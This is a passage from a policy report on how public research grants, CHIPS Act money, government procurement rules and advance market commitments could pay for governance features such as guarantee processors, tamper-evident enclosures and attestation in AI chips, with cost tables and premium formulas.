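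A guarantee processor is a good candidate for the toolkit because it is much simpler than the AI chip beside it. Aarne and Petrie think its logic and firmware are particularly suited to checking after the fact, but physical defences are not. The toolkit would therefore do little for the enclosure. ARIA publishes it openly by default, so a FlexHEG team could use it without a grant. The programme still had unallocated money for applications in May 2026, but it ends in late 2027.

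### DARPA and the other agencies

Longview's interest in a DARPA programme on tamper resistance suggests that Longview knew of no suitable one in 2025. DARPA does have relevant experience from its older AISS programme, which set out to automate the work of adding security to a chip design so that chipmakers would need little money or expertise. According to the University of Maryland, teams led by Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman were to address four threats: leaks through side channels such as power use, reverse engineering, tampering in the supply chain, and malicious circuits.

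Tools like these could save a chipmaker's engineers some time on chip integration, but they wouldn't give the company a reason to add a feature its customers dislike.

It is less clear what the UK AI Security Institute, the EU and IARPA (the American intelligence agencies' research funder) have paid for in this area. Defence and intelligence agencies may also keep some of their work on tampering secret, in which case civilian regulators and treaty partners cannot use it.

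### GUARD and other military projects

GUARD, a US defence project, may be the closest thing to a publicly funded governed chip. It has $4.8 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole FlexHEG round. Northrop Grumman leads it, the University of Maryland looks for vulnerabilities, and the research organisation Battelle models the security. According to the Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects*, the project is pairing commercial Nvidia GPUs with a separate security component, called a "root of security". It protects stored data and checks that the surroundings are safe before it lets the GPU process anything critical.

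This is much like a guarantee processor that can refuse. A regulator could use the same arrangement with a different condition, such as a valid licence or an approved location.

The military also has a better reason than a cloud company to worry about physical attacks. GUARD is for equipment near the front line, which an enemy could capture and take apart in a laboratory, so it has to survive attacks like TEE.fail.

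A GUARD module doesn't need to be secure against the army that owns it, so the army can safely control its keys and settings. Giving the owner that control would defeat the purpose of a governed chip. GUARD's designers also want a small module that uses little power, while a data centre needs thousands of hot GPUs working together. A security component that works well on one GPU in a vehicle could slow down a training run or overheat in a rack.

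GUARD aims to raise its technology from readiness level 2 or 3 to level 5, the top of the prototype stage. Even if it succeeds, someone would have to redesign the result for data centres and then attack it again. The Department of Defense is paying for several related projects:

| Project | Budget | Lead | Possible use in a governed chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | $4.8 million | Northrop Grumman | Security component that decides whether a GPU may run |
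| ARC-V | $7.8 million | Idaho Scientific | Hardened processor that could serve as a guarantee processor |
| IMCRYPTO | $2.8 million | University of Notre Dame | Faster encryption of traffic leaving the chip |
| PoSiP | $0.6 million | Army Research Laboratory | Printable ink that destroys electronics after tampering |
| SAMSE | $0.99 million | US Army | Survey of security features, known flaws and testing methods |
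| DDWS | $9.2 million | HII Mission Technologies | Very little, since it is mainly for radar and electronic warfare |

Excluding DDWS, these budgets total about $17 million, compared with $7 million to $15 million for the two donor calls. The military money pays for real components, but it is hard to know how much of it a governance project could use.

ARC-V shows the difficulty. Idaho Scientific is developing a small, hardened processor over three years and expects to sell it to data centres, banks and hospitals as well as defence companies. A regulator who needed a guarantee processor quickly might find it attractive. But the design combines a processor licensed from Synopsys with Idaho Scientific's own memory protection, so a rival state that insisted on inspecting the whole design would probably be refused.

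The ink is an even worse fit. The Army wants it to physically destroy a device, which makes sense for a missile, but a data-centre operator would worry about a false alarm ruining an expensive GPU. Petrie and colleagues treat permanent destruction as optional, since wiping the chip's keys is enough to stop it signing false claims. Researchers are also still working on the ink's shelf life and on getting consistent effects.

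SAMSE could be the most reusable programme for its size, because the Army is compiling the tools and techniques that a laboratory needs to evaluate chips in advanced packages. If the Army published them, a civilian testing team would save some work but would still have to pay for the GPUs.

Secure Enclave, a far larger defence programme, pays for the capacity to make advanced chips that meet military requirements (Albon 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). Despite its name, it has nothing to do with enclosing AI chips. Trusted factories help against flaws planted during manufacturing, but mainly from the point of view of the government that trusts the factory.

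### The CHIPS Act's $11 billion

The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the US Commerce Department $11 billion for semiconductor research and another $39 billion for factories and equipment. The $11 billion is the largest pool of public research money that could plausibly get a governance feature into a production chip. The department had spent very little of it by the summer of 2026. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) that the department had spent $506.8 million, about 5%, and had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion.

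Most of the cancelled money belonged to Natcast, a non-profit with $7.4 billion to run a national semiconductor research centre. Natcast had signed up 200 companies and universities and was planning a prototyping facility to help move technology from the laboratory to full-scale production. A small team with a guarantee processor design might have joined and used the facility to turn the design into a chip without going through Nvidia. In August 2025 the department told Natcast that it had been set up in violation of federal law and that its agreement was void. Natcast laid off its staff and closed the next month.

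The department now gives out research money mainly through an open call run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of its agencies. NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2025) sets out the terms. Two of the listed topics could cover governance features: measurement methods "for security and supply chain verification", and standards for provenance and security. The first comes from the law that created the research programme, so it should survive a change of administration better than most topics.

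Project budgets submitted to NIST should be at least $10 million. At $250,000 per person-year, Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply labour costs of $0.5 million to $2.5 million for tamper-evident housings and $2.5 million to $10 million for a guarantee processor. Neither project would normally qualify alone. A team that took on the whole retrofit programme would easily qualify, but no Survival and Flourishing Fund grantee has used the fund's money for work on anything like that scale. The minimum applies to the project's budget rather than the award, so NIST can pay only part and expect the applicant to find the rest.

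The government can also ask for shares, licences or royalties in return for funding, and every award under the call so far appears to involve a minority shareholding, according to Mayer Brown's *CHIPS Act Funding Opportunities* (2026). In April 2026 the department used NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2026) to add an investment fund that buys stakes in companies without tying the money to a specific project.

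These terms suit a start-up with a product to sell but are a poor fit for public goods. Nobody can earn a return on a list of attacks or a test result that anyone can read for free, and although a non-profit can apply, it has no shares to offer.

Shareholdings would also create a conflict of interest. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms chipmakers have to use. If it owned part of a company that sold one of them, its rule could raise the value of its shares. Competitors would have good reason to complain, even if the department chose on merit.

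### Has any of it gone to governance features?

None of the large awards that GAO describes is for location verification, workload attestation or enclosures for AI chips. From September 2025 to July 2026 the department made three new awards, worth $900 million, for a light source used in chipmaking, AI that searches for new materials, and chips that survive harsh environments. It also announced about $2 billion for quantum computing.

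The nearest match came on 29 July 2026, when the Department of Commerce signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million. OBSIDIA Semiconductors would get up to $34 million to identify counterfeit or malicious components without damaging them, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. A scanner like this might later help states relying on FlexHEG check that devices leaving a factory match the agreed design, though it doesn't show where a chip is or what it is doing. Petrie and colleagues expect states to make this check by taking samples apart, but a non-destructive test could cover many more devices.

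NIST also gave a small business $283,427 to manage manufacturing measurements in a way that improves hardware security and the tracking of components. The award is one of 17 to small businesses, worth about $4.8 million in total. Six others in NIST's *CHIPS R&D Office Awards* are for technologies such as specialised cameras, cooling systems and heat measurement.

In October the department announced up to $389 million more for four companies working on power semiconductors, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). This brings the announced total to roughly $4.2 billion, of which OBSIDIA's share is less than 1%.

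This doesn't prove that the government considered and rejected governance features, since it may be that nobody submitted a good proposal. The call stays open until September 2029, and it is also an obvious source of money for the research that the June text of the Chip Security Act requires but does not fund.

### Changing priorities and slow contracts

GAO estimates that the national research centre lost at least two years of planning time when its plan changed. A governance project that depended on the centre would have missed about one generation of AI chips.

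Other recipients had similar trouble. The Semiconductor Research Corporation won $285 million in January 2025 for an institute that would simulate chip factories, and it had registered more than 100 members when the department terminated the award in December. One of three companies and universities with $100 million awards for chip packaging kept completing milestones without being paid from May 2025 to February 2026, then stopped work. A start-up the size of TamperSec could not go nine months without money, though a large company can.

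The new call makes it easier for the government to stop funding a project. NIST pays for one phase at a time, and it funds the next only if the project has performed well, money is available and the work is still relevant to the agency's priorities. Paying in stages is sensible, but in the hypothetical example of a $20 million first stage, the funder stopped only when the technology failed. Under the new call, a successful project can lose its funding because an election changed the department's priorities, and a company can't prevent that with better engineering.

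Government contracts also take months to sign. The department announced its quantum letters of intent on 21 May 2026. It signed the first five final awards, worth up to $775 million, on 8 September, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*. It finalized its award to Diraq, another quantum company, on 24 November, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026). Signing therefore took about three and a half to six months after the department announced its choices, on top of the time it took to make them. Longview's target for a decision was three months.

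A six-month delay is tolerable for a five-year project, and these awards are hundreds of times larger than a typical donor's grant. The delay does more harm to adversarial testing, because a laboratory may want to attack a new feature before the chipmaker finishes the next design.

### Why other countries may not trust the result

If the United States paid for an excellent guarantee processor and offered it to China as part of a treaty, Chinese engineers would want to know whether American agencies had hidden a flaw in it. Aarne and Petrie mention two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which people have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses. NIST, which now runs the CHIPS research programme, published the second standard and withdrew it in 2014. It would therefore find it especially hard to persuade a rival that its hardware had no hidden flaws.

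Publishing the design helps, but Aarne and Petrie think it might not be enough, because a good backdoor looks like an ordinary design choice. They suggest that experts from each side could demand a justification for every decision in an existing design. If that failed, the states could design a new one together. They think a joint design may be most necessary for the enclosure, since nobody can prove mathematically that a physical barrier works.

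States that can't cooperate even that far could each supply a guarantee processor. All traffic would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Each side might also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie imagine this duplication raising the extra cost from 5% to 10%, and hope the increase wouldn't make the scheme unworkable. They guess that buyers would accept more than 5% only with high-level support, so duplicated hardware probably needs governments that badly want the treaty.

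Distrust matters much less for export control, where the American government mainly has to convince itself, although foreign customers may still object. For a treaty, early research money from several countries would be more useful than the same amount from one, even if it made the project slower. ARIA's study has a small advantage because Britain doesn't make leading AI chips, although China is unlikely to regard it as neutral.

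### Getting into a production chip

Public money could add most to what donors can do at the chip integration stage. According to GAO's audit, one company received $32.1 million from the CHIPS factory programme for "design porting", which means adapting a chip's design to a different factory or a newer generation of chip. Adding a governance feature is a different job, and probably a smaller one in most cases, but judging by this figure, changing a commercial chip can cost tens of millions of dollars. That is too much for the known donors but a small item in an $11 billion programme.

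Nvidia is unlikely to want the money, because it spends more than that on research every day and would have to consider giving the government shares in return. A smaller chip designer might accept. The July letters include up to $75 million for Extropic, which is developing an unusual kind of low-energy AI processor and could meet a condition about attestation at little cost while the design is still changing. However, governed chips from a company with few customers would account for very little computing.

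A better target may be a component that many chipmakers buy. GlobalFoundries would receive up to $300 million to speed up work on optical links that sit beside AI processors. These links carry data into and out of the chip, which is where a guarantee processor needs to be. The announcement gives no sign that anyone has considered this use. A security check might slow the links too much, but a design study would be enough to find out.

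The government has had at least one much stronger opportunity to bargain. In August 2025 it renegotiated $7.865 billion of factory grants to Intel, which designs AI chips and also makes chips for other companies. The government dropped the construction milestones that Intel had yet to meet and received 9.9% of the company's shares. It could also have asked for a tamper-evident server or better attestation, which would have cost very little compared with the grants. The stake was worth about $44.6 billion by July 2026, but it is passive, so the government was in a better position to ask before it signed.

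## Procurement requirements for government computing

A government can also get governance features built by requiring them in the chips it buys. If an agency writes a feature into its specification for AI chips, any supplier that wants the contract has to build it and recover the cost through the price. The agency needs no research budget for this, and usually no new law. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write new security rules for the AI it buys, but neither that law nor any other public purchasing rule in the United States, Britain or the EU appears to require a governance feature.

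### How a specification pays for a feature

The supplier first pays to design the feature and show that its product meets the specification, then recovers the money as the agency takes delivery. Whether this works depends mostly on how many chips the agency buys. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that preparing a feature costs $100 million, and that chips sell for $36,000 to $50,000 each, the price implied by the smuggling estimates. The table shows how much the chip price would have to rise for a single government purchase to cover the whole cost.

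| Chips in the purchase | Value of the chips | Increase needed to recover $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $36–50 million | 200–280% |
| 10,000 | $360–500 million | 20–28% |
| 100,000 | $3.6–5 billion | 2–3% |

Petrie and Aarne's guesses about what buyers would accept imply that a purchase of 100,000 chips could include the feature if a rule required it, while adding it to a purchase of 10,000 chips would reach or exceed the 20% limit even with high-level support. The supplier could charge less if it expected to sell the feature to other customers too, but would have to charge more if the feature made each chip more expensive to produce.

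What an agency can require also depends on the type of contract. An agency that buys servers outright is choosing among finished products. It can ask for seals, an enclosure or different firmware, but no bidder can change the silicon before the delivery date. The agency also owns the machines afterwards, so it has little use for a mechanism for monitoring the owner, and an intelligence agency would object to a chip that reports its location.

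Laboratories order supercomputers years ahead, sometimes before the chipmaker has finished the chips. The US Department of Energy has also paid for some of the design work. In 2017 its PathForward programme offered six companies, including AMD, Intel and Nvidia, $258 million to develop technology for its next machines, and required them to cover at least 40% of the total cost. The programme focused on speed, reliability and energy use, but a laboratory could include better attestation or a tamper-evident package in similar requirements, early enough for the chipmaker to change the design.

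An agency that rents cloud capacity deals with a company that buys far more chips than the agency ever could. Renting also brings the agency's interests closer to a regulator's, because neither owns the machines. The agency wants hardware that protects its data from the cloud company's staff, who can open the servers, and a regulator checking on a chip's owner needs much the same protection. If a government tenant insisted on protection from physical attacks like TEE.fail, it would be paying for the last stage of hardening, which private customers have mostly not bought.

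### A requirement needs a test

Petrie and colleagues suggest two ways for governments to use their purchasing power. Governments could require tamper protection and attestation in chips they buy for high-security uses, as long as this did not significantly hamper the purchase. They could also add both to data-centre security standards, such as those of FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for American agencies. In many cases, though, the lack of standards for parts such as tamper protection would make this difficult.

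A vague security requirement is a serious obstacle because an official has to decide which bids comply. If the specification only requires a product to be "tamper-proof", every bidder can claim to meet it, and a losing bidder can protest that the official judged unfairly. A usable specification would list the attacks, the tools and time the attacker gets, and the laboratories that run the test. American law also favours open competition, so an agency has to justify any requirement that only one company can meet.

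It is hard to write a good test until somebody has attacked a few prototypes, and companies have little reason to build commercial prototypes until they know what test they will face. A purchasing rule can't solve this, so somebody else has to pay for the standard. In January 2024 CNAS recommended that the White House set up a working group, led by NIST, to get governance mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre chips. It also recommended that NIST publish standards and reference implementations, which are working examples that companies can copy. Fifteen months later, Petrie and colleagues still described the standards as missing.

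An agency that wants to move quickly could start with the parts that laboratories can already test. FIPS 140 covers modules that store and use cryptographic keys, so a specification could require the chip's key store to pass at a given level without waiting for a standard for the whole enclosure. To buy something that nobody can test yet, the agency would need a development contract or an advance commitment.

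### What the rules ask for now

The most relevant law is section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The Secretary of Defense has to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the department buys, then apply it to contractors through the purchasing rules. The framework has to cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, theft and tampering. For the most capable AI systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

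These measures are meant to protect the Pentagon's AI from theft and sabotage, so none of them is a governance feature. The definition of covered technology lists source code, model weights, training methods, data and testing software. It does not name chips, but it does include "all associated components" of an AI system, and the rules can apply to companies that only store or host one. The Pentagon could probably use this to make a cloud company keep its most capable models in tamper-evident servers with hardware attestation, though the section does not require the Pentagon to do so.

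Section 1513 could also take a long time to affect contracts. It sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, as *CMMC For AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out. CMMC, the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors, started with a provision in the fiscal year 2020 defence act, which became law in December 2019. The Pentagon finalised the certification only in autumn 2025. At that pace, section 1513 would start to affect contracts in late 2031.

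Pentagon leaders also want to adopt AI quickly. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that includes the line "speed wins". In June, President Trump ordered a review of purchasing so that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. A feature that required waiting for the next generation of chips would do badly in that comparison.

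Section 1512 of the same act also deals with ordinary security, requiring a security policy for the AI used inside the department. The policy covers risks such as counterfeit parts, data poisoning and jailbreaks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the House Armed Services Committee summarises the cyber subcommittee's part of the House version. The summary includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, a framework for deploying models faster and an update of the policy on autonomous weapons,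 but no governance feature for chips.

Other parts of the bills could make such a feature easier or harder to require. The Senate committee's version would make the department buy AI hardware and cloud services competitively and give priority to technology that works with several vendors, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. That would favour an open design like Caliptra over a feature that only Nvidia offers. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House version would limit the purchasing clauses that apply to commercial products. This could make it harder to add special requirements for AI chips, which are commercial products.

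The Chip Security Act would not fill the gap even if the final bill included it, because the June text that Huizenga offered covers exports, and American agencies do most of their computing in the United States.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers", according to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST were to lead the work. These standards would be the obvious place to include a test of tamper protection, because the plan addressed attacks by foreign states. The plan also recommended exploring location verification, but for export controls rather than for the government's own data centres. If the intelligence agencies keep the finished standards secret, commercial suppliers won't be able to adopt them.

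The European and British rules also cover ordinary security, and neither set requires chips to prove where they are or what they have been computing. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, makers of digital products must meet basic security requirements, and public buyers must take those requirements into account. Britain's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary.

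### Encryption modules and security chips

FIPS 140, a standard for encryption modules, is the closest thing to a successful precedent. NIST published its first modern version in January 1994. In July 1995 NIST and Canada's Communications Security Establishment started a validation programme, in which private laboratories test each module at the vendor's expense and the two governments certify it. American agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information, and since 2002 they have not been able to waive the rule.

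The programme has issued about 5,000 certificates. In an early survey of 164 modules that vendors had submitted as finished products, NIST reported that testing laboratories had found security flaws in 80, or almost half.

The standard also changed commercial products, but unevenly. Microsoft, Apple and Google put validated modules in software they supply to everybody, and the International Organization for Standardization published its own version of the standard in 2006. But many products have a separate "FIPS mode" that few customers other than governments and their contractors switch on. In 2014 Microsoft stopped recommending that its other customers use the mode in Windows.

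Certification is also slow, and in recent years vendors have often waited more than a year for a certificate. New generations of AI chips come out about every two years, so a wait that long would use up half the time before the next generation arrived. Each certificate covers only one exact version of a module, so a vendor that fixes a flaw may have to offer customers a choice between the certified version and the repaired one.

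In July 2007, the Defense Department told its offices to buy new computers with trusted platform modules (TPMs) where available. A TPM is a small security chip that stores cryptographic keys and records what software a computer loads when it starts. An industry group had published version 1.2 of the TPM specification in 2003, and manufacturers were already fitting the chips in business laptops when the Pentagon issued its rule. Because the Pentagon was asking for a standard part that any supplier could get, suppliers didn't need to create a government version.

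The Pentagon's rule probably helped make TPMs normal in business computers, but many companies never switched theirs on, and home computers often lacked one. Microsoft then required TPMs in most new Windows 10 machines from July 2016, and made them a condition of running Windows 11 in October 2021. TPMs reached nearly every new PC only when a dominant software company required them, nine years or more after the Pentagon's rule.

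The Pentagon wanted TPMs to protect data on its own computers, including lost laptops. CNAS points out that many multiplayer games now use them to stop players from cheating. Organisations bought TPMs for their own protection, but the chips now also act as a check on the computer's owner, which is what a regulator would need from an AI chip. However, they are a weak check on anyone with physical access to the computer. In 2024 a security researcher with a circuit board costing under $10 took less than a minute to read an older Lenovo laptop's disk-encryption key as it left the TPM.

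In the 1990s the US government tried to create a market for the Clipper chip by buying telephones that contained it, but the Justice Department was the only significant customer. Companies had their own reasons to want good encryption and protected laptops, but they gained nothing from Clipper, which mainly helped investigators listen in. This suggests that government purchases could help spread attestation and tamper protection, which cloud customers also want. Offline licensing would be more likely to fail to attract other buyers, as Clipper did.

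### How much of the market governments control

Government orders for the largest public AI systems are big enough to pay for a feature, but small compared with the market. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs for Argonne National Laboratory. At the prices used above, the chips would be worth $3.6 billion to $5 billion. Nvidia's revenue passed $200 billion in the year ending January 2026, so the chips would be about 2% of that year's sales. Companies also provide some of the investment in Solstice and share the machine, so the department may not be free to set all the terms.

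European machines are much smaller. Jupiter in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and Isambard-AI in Britain has about 5,400. To recover $100 million from a single machine, a supplier would have to raise chip prices by 8 to 12% for Jupiter or 37 to 51% for Isambard-AI. European governments could make the increase much smaller by agreeing on one specification and using it for several machines.

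Governments' share of AI computing power has also been shrinking. Epoch AI estimated that private companies' share of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracks rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. A procurement requirement that might have affected the market in 2019 would have much less effect now.

Governments have more influence over Nvidia's rivals. AMD supplied the processors for El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that cost about $600 million. AMD's AI chip sales were a little over $5 billion in 2024. AMD received only part of the $600 million, because Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the machine, and it delivered the processors over more than one year. Even so, a customer of that size could reasonably expect AMD to consider a security feature, and if AMD built one, other laboratories could start asking Nvidia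 for it.

The sums in cloud computing are larger but harder to use. Amazon said in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for American government customers. That budget covers buildings and power as well as chips, but it could easily pay for a $100 million feature. But Amazon plans to put this capacity in separate regions reserved for government work, so a special requirement could produce a version that only the government uses.

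### Scarce chips and shared servers

When chips are scarce, a chipmaker can sell its whole output to customers who ask for nothing special. An agency with an unusual requirement may then have to pay more or wait longer, and a supplier may not bid at all. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has let the Pentagon move its orders ahead of other customers', but a supplier could refuse an order for something it didn't already make. The Pentagon could therefore get priority for ordinary GPUs, but not for GPUs with governance features that no supplier yet made.

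This objection is strongest for changes to silicon, which take up scarce engineering time, and weaker for firmware and seals. Adding a seal to a server takes no capacity from the chip factory, and other companies can do the work.

A government contract can be worth more to a supplier than its price. A company that supplies a famous national laboratory can advertise the fact, and a chipmaker that depends on Washington for export licences has reason to keep agencies happy. Crowell & Moring expect the section 1513 rules to significantly affect AI security standards in the general market, and think the rules may help create standards beyond national security. That is plausible for rules about how contractors store model weights, because contractors can use one set of procedures for all their customers. Prestige probably isn't enough to get a new chip feature built unless the feature is cheap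 and other customers at least don't mind it.

Shared cloud hardware is a better reason to expect government requirements to benefit other customers. Cloud companies prefer to run the same equipment everywhere, because each extra type of server needs its own spare parts, software and trained staff. Amazon, for example, uses its Nitro security hardware in both its government and commercial regions. If an agency asked for stronger attestation and Amazon built it into Nitro, commercial customers would get it too.

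A government could put more pressure on suppliers by making its contracts depend on what they do in the rest of their business. The defence act for fiscal year 2019 effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, as Basumallik and colleagues note. From August 2020 it also barred agencies from contracting with companies that used such equipment in their own systems, even if that use was unrelated to the contract. A similar rule could require cloud companies that sell to the government to use attestation on every AI server they run.

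However, avoiding two named manufacturers, when others sell similar products, is much easier than adding a feature to hundreds of thousands of machines. A cloud company might also decide that the government's business didn't justify adding it. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, awarded in December 2022, allows up to $9 billion of spending over about five and a half years, shared among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An equal share of the maximum would be about $400 million a year, compared with Amazon's cloud revenue of more than $100 billion in 2024.

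### Subsidised pilots in public services

Most governments have even less purchasing power than these. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes that development banks, bilateral agreements or dedicated funds subsidise the first governed chips in health systems, farming advice services and education platforms in the Global South. Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle to governed chips than engineering, and chose these uses because the benefits would be most visible there and the political drawbacks smallest.

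The extra cost of governance would be small. A pilot with 1,000 chips would need $36 million to $50 million of hardware, and if the governance feature added 5% to the price, a donor could cover the increase for $1.8 million to $2.5 million. But many countries can't afford the chips themselves. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. If the donor also had to pay for the hardware, the cost would be about twenty times as high.

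No chipmaker would design a feature for an order of 1,000 chips, so the pilots could begin only after somebody else had paid for a working product. The pilots would then test that product in deployment. For example, a health service with an unreliable internet connection would soon find out whether a governed chip kept working after it missed a check-in, which engineers in a California laboratory might not think to test.

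The pilots would reveal less about the rules that matter for frontier AI. One rule Gomes suggests starting with would require chips to keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size. Hospitals and schools would mostly run models that others had trained, so this rule would rarely apply to them.

The offer also has a political problem, because poorer countries would be the first to host chips that report on their users while the United States bought ordinary chips for itself. Gomes wants regional bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur to run the verification so that richer countries don't control it. That would help, but the offer would be more convincing if the governments promoting governed chips also bought them for their own data centres.

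## Advance commitments to buy governed chips

An agency that buys servers this year can't order an enclosure that nobody has finished designing, but it could promise now to buy servers that have one as soon as somebody makes them. In an advance market commitment, a sponsor makes a binding promise, before a product exists, to buy or subsidise a set amount of it if it meets a specification. Economists devised the idea for vaccines, and a group of companies has since used it to buy carbon removal.

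Nobody appears to have publicly offered an advance commitment to buy governed chips. The British government has made one for AI chips, apparently without asking for any governance feature. CNAS has proposed that the American government reward governance features with export permission rather than money.

### How a commitment works

For governed chips, the process might go like this:

1. The sponsor publishes a specification. For example, a chip must prove its location to within 500 km, lose no more than 2% of its speed, and protect its signing key from an attacker who has the chip, a good laboratory and three months.
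2. The sponsor sets the money aside and signs a contract stating how many chips it will pay for, how much extra it will pay for each, and until when.
3. Chipmakers develop the feature at their own expense, in whatever way they like.
4. A laboratory that works for neither side attacks samples and decides whether they meet the specification.
5. The sponsor pays as governed chips reach customers. If no chip passes, it pays nothing.

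Instead of buying governed chips itself, a sponsor could pay a top-up whenever a cloud company bought one. The original plan for vaccines, described in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), was similar. Donors would top up the price that poor countries paid, and the manufacturer would agree to charge those countries little more than the cost of production. Buying 100,000 chips at $40,000 each costs $4 billion, while a 10% top-up on the same chips costs $400 million. Sales would also show whether anybody wants the chips, since customers would still pay part of the price. Kremer and colleagues value customers' own payments because they stop a sponsor from wasting money on a product that meets the specification but not the customers' needs.

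A grant pays for work whatever the result, so the funder has to choose a team before anyone knows which design is best. An advance commitment leaves that judgment to the firms, which usually know more about their own chances. The drawback is that a firm needs money to operate until it delivers, though investors might lend against a contract they trusted.

An advance commitment differs from ordinary procurement mainly in when the buyer makes its promise. A firm that develops a product before negotiating has already spent its money, so a powerful buyer can push the price down towards the cost of production. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and firms that expect it invest too little. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models a commitment as a solution.

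Nvidia has too many customers for a government to bargain down its prices in this way. But once Nvidia has a working feature, Congress can do something similar by requiring the feature and paying nothing for it. An advance commitment would help with this only if the sponsor still had to pay after Congress passed a mandate.

### The premium a chipmaker would need

A firm that cares only about profit should accept a commitment if

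*p* × *Q* × (*s* − *c*) ≥ *F*,

where *p* is the chance that it succeeds, *Q* is the number of chips the sponsor will pay for, *s* is the premium per chip, *c* is the added cost of making each chip with the feature, and *F* is the fixed cost of developing it. The left side is what the firm can expect to earn, and the right side is what it spends even if it fails.

Take some invented figures. Development costs $200 million and has an even chance of success, the sponsor will pay for 100,000 chips, and the feature adds $200 to the cost of each. The smallest premium that works is

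$200 + $200 million ÷ (0.5 × 100,000) = $4,200.

A successful chipmaker would collect $420 million. The sponsor has an even chance of paying nothing, so its expected payment is $210 million, close to the $200 million it would spend on a grant for the same work. But under the commitment, the chipmaker loses its own money if the project fails, which discourages weak projects. A firm that privately put its chances of success at one in ten would expect to collect only $42 million and wouldn't start, though it would accept the grant.

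The result is very sensitive to the size of the order and the chance of success.

| Chance of success | Premium if the sponsor pays for 10,000 chips | Premium if it pays for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $22,400 | $2,400 |
| 50% | $40,200 | $4,200 |
| 10% | $200,200 | $20,200 |

With an order of 10,000 chips, even a nearly finished feature would raise the price of a $40,000 chip by more than half. Few governments buy 100,000 AI chips at a time, so several would probably have to pool their orders or subsidise private buyers.

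Grants for early work can lower the premium. Suppose donors pay $20 million for a design study, a prototype and an independent attack, and a design that survives has a 90% chance of reaching production. The chipmaker then has $180 million left to spend and needs a premium of only $2,200 per chip.

Delay, by contrast, raises the premium. If the chipmaker spends its $200 million now, gets paid in four years, and wants a return of 10% a year, it has to earn back $293 million. The original premium of $4,200 then becomes about $6,060.

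### When chips are scarce

The formula assumes that the chipmaker can fill the sponsor's order without turning other customers away. In a shortage it can't, so the premium also has to cover *d*, the profit it loses on displaced orders for each governed chip it delivers:

*p* × *Q* × (*s* − *c* − *d*) ≥ *F*.

If the sponsor or its customers pay the full market price plus the premium, *d* may be small, because each governed chip sold replaces an ordinary sale. But governed chips could use more of a scarce resource, such as time on test equipment. Suppose an ordinary chip earns $28,000 in profit and 100,000 governed chips take the capacity of 105,000 ordinary ones. The chipmaker then loses 5,000 sales and $140 million in profit, or $1,400 per governed chip, which brings the premium it needs to $5,600 per chip. If the sponsor insisted on a price close to the cost of production, as in the vaccine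 plan, the premium would also have to replace nearly all the profit on an ordinary sale, bringing it to about $33,600.

Engineers are also scarce, and their time could matter more than factory space. Nvidia's revenue averaged more than $3.8 billion a week in the year ending January 2026. If work on the feature delayed the next generation of chips by a week, and the delay cost Nvidia a tenth of a week's revenue, the fixed cost would rise by about $385 million and the premium would rise to about $11,900. A chipmaker therefore has good reason to be reluctant to change its main product, and a sponsor would do better to start with parts that other companies can design.

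### The vaccine commitment

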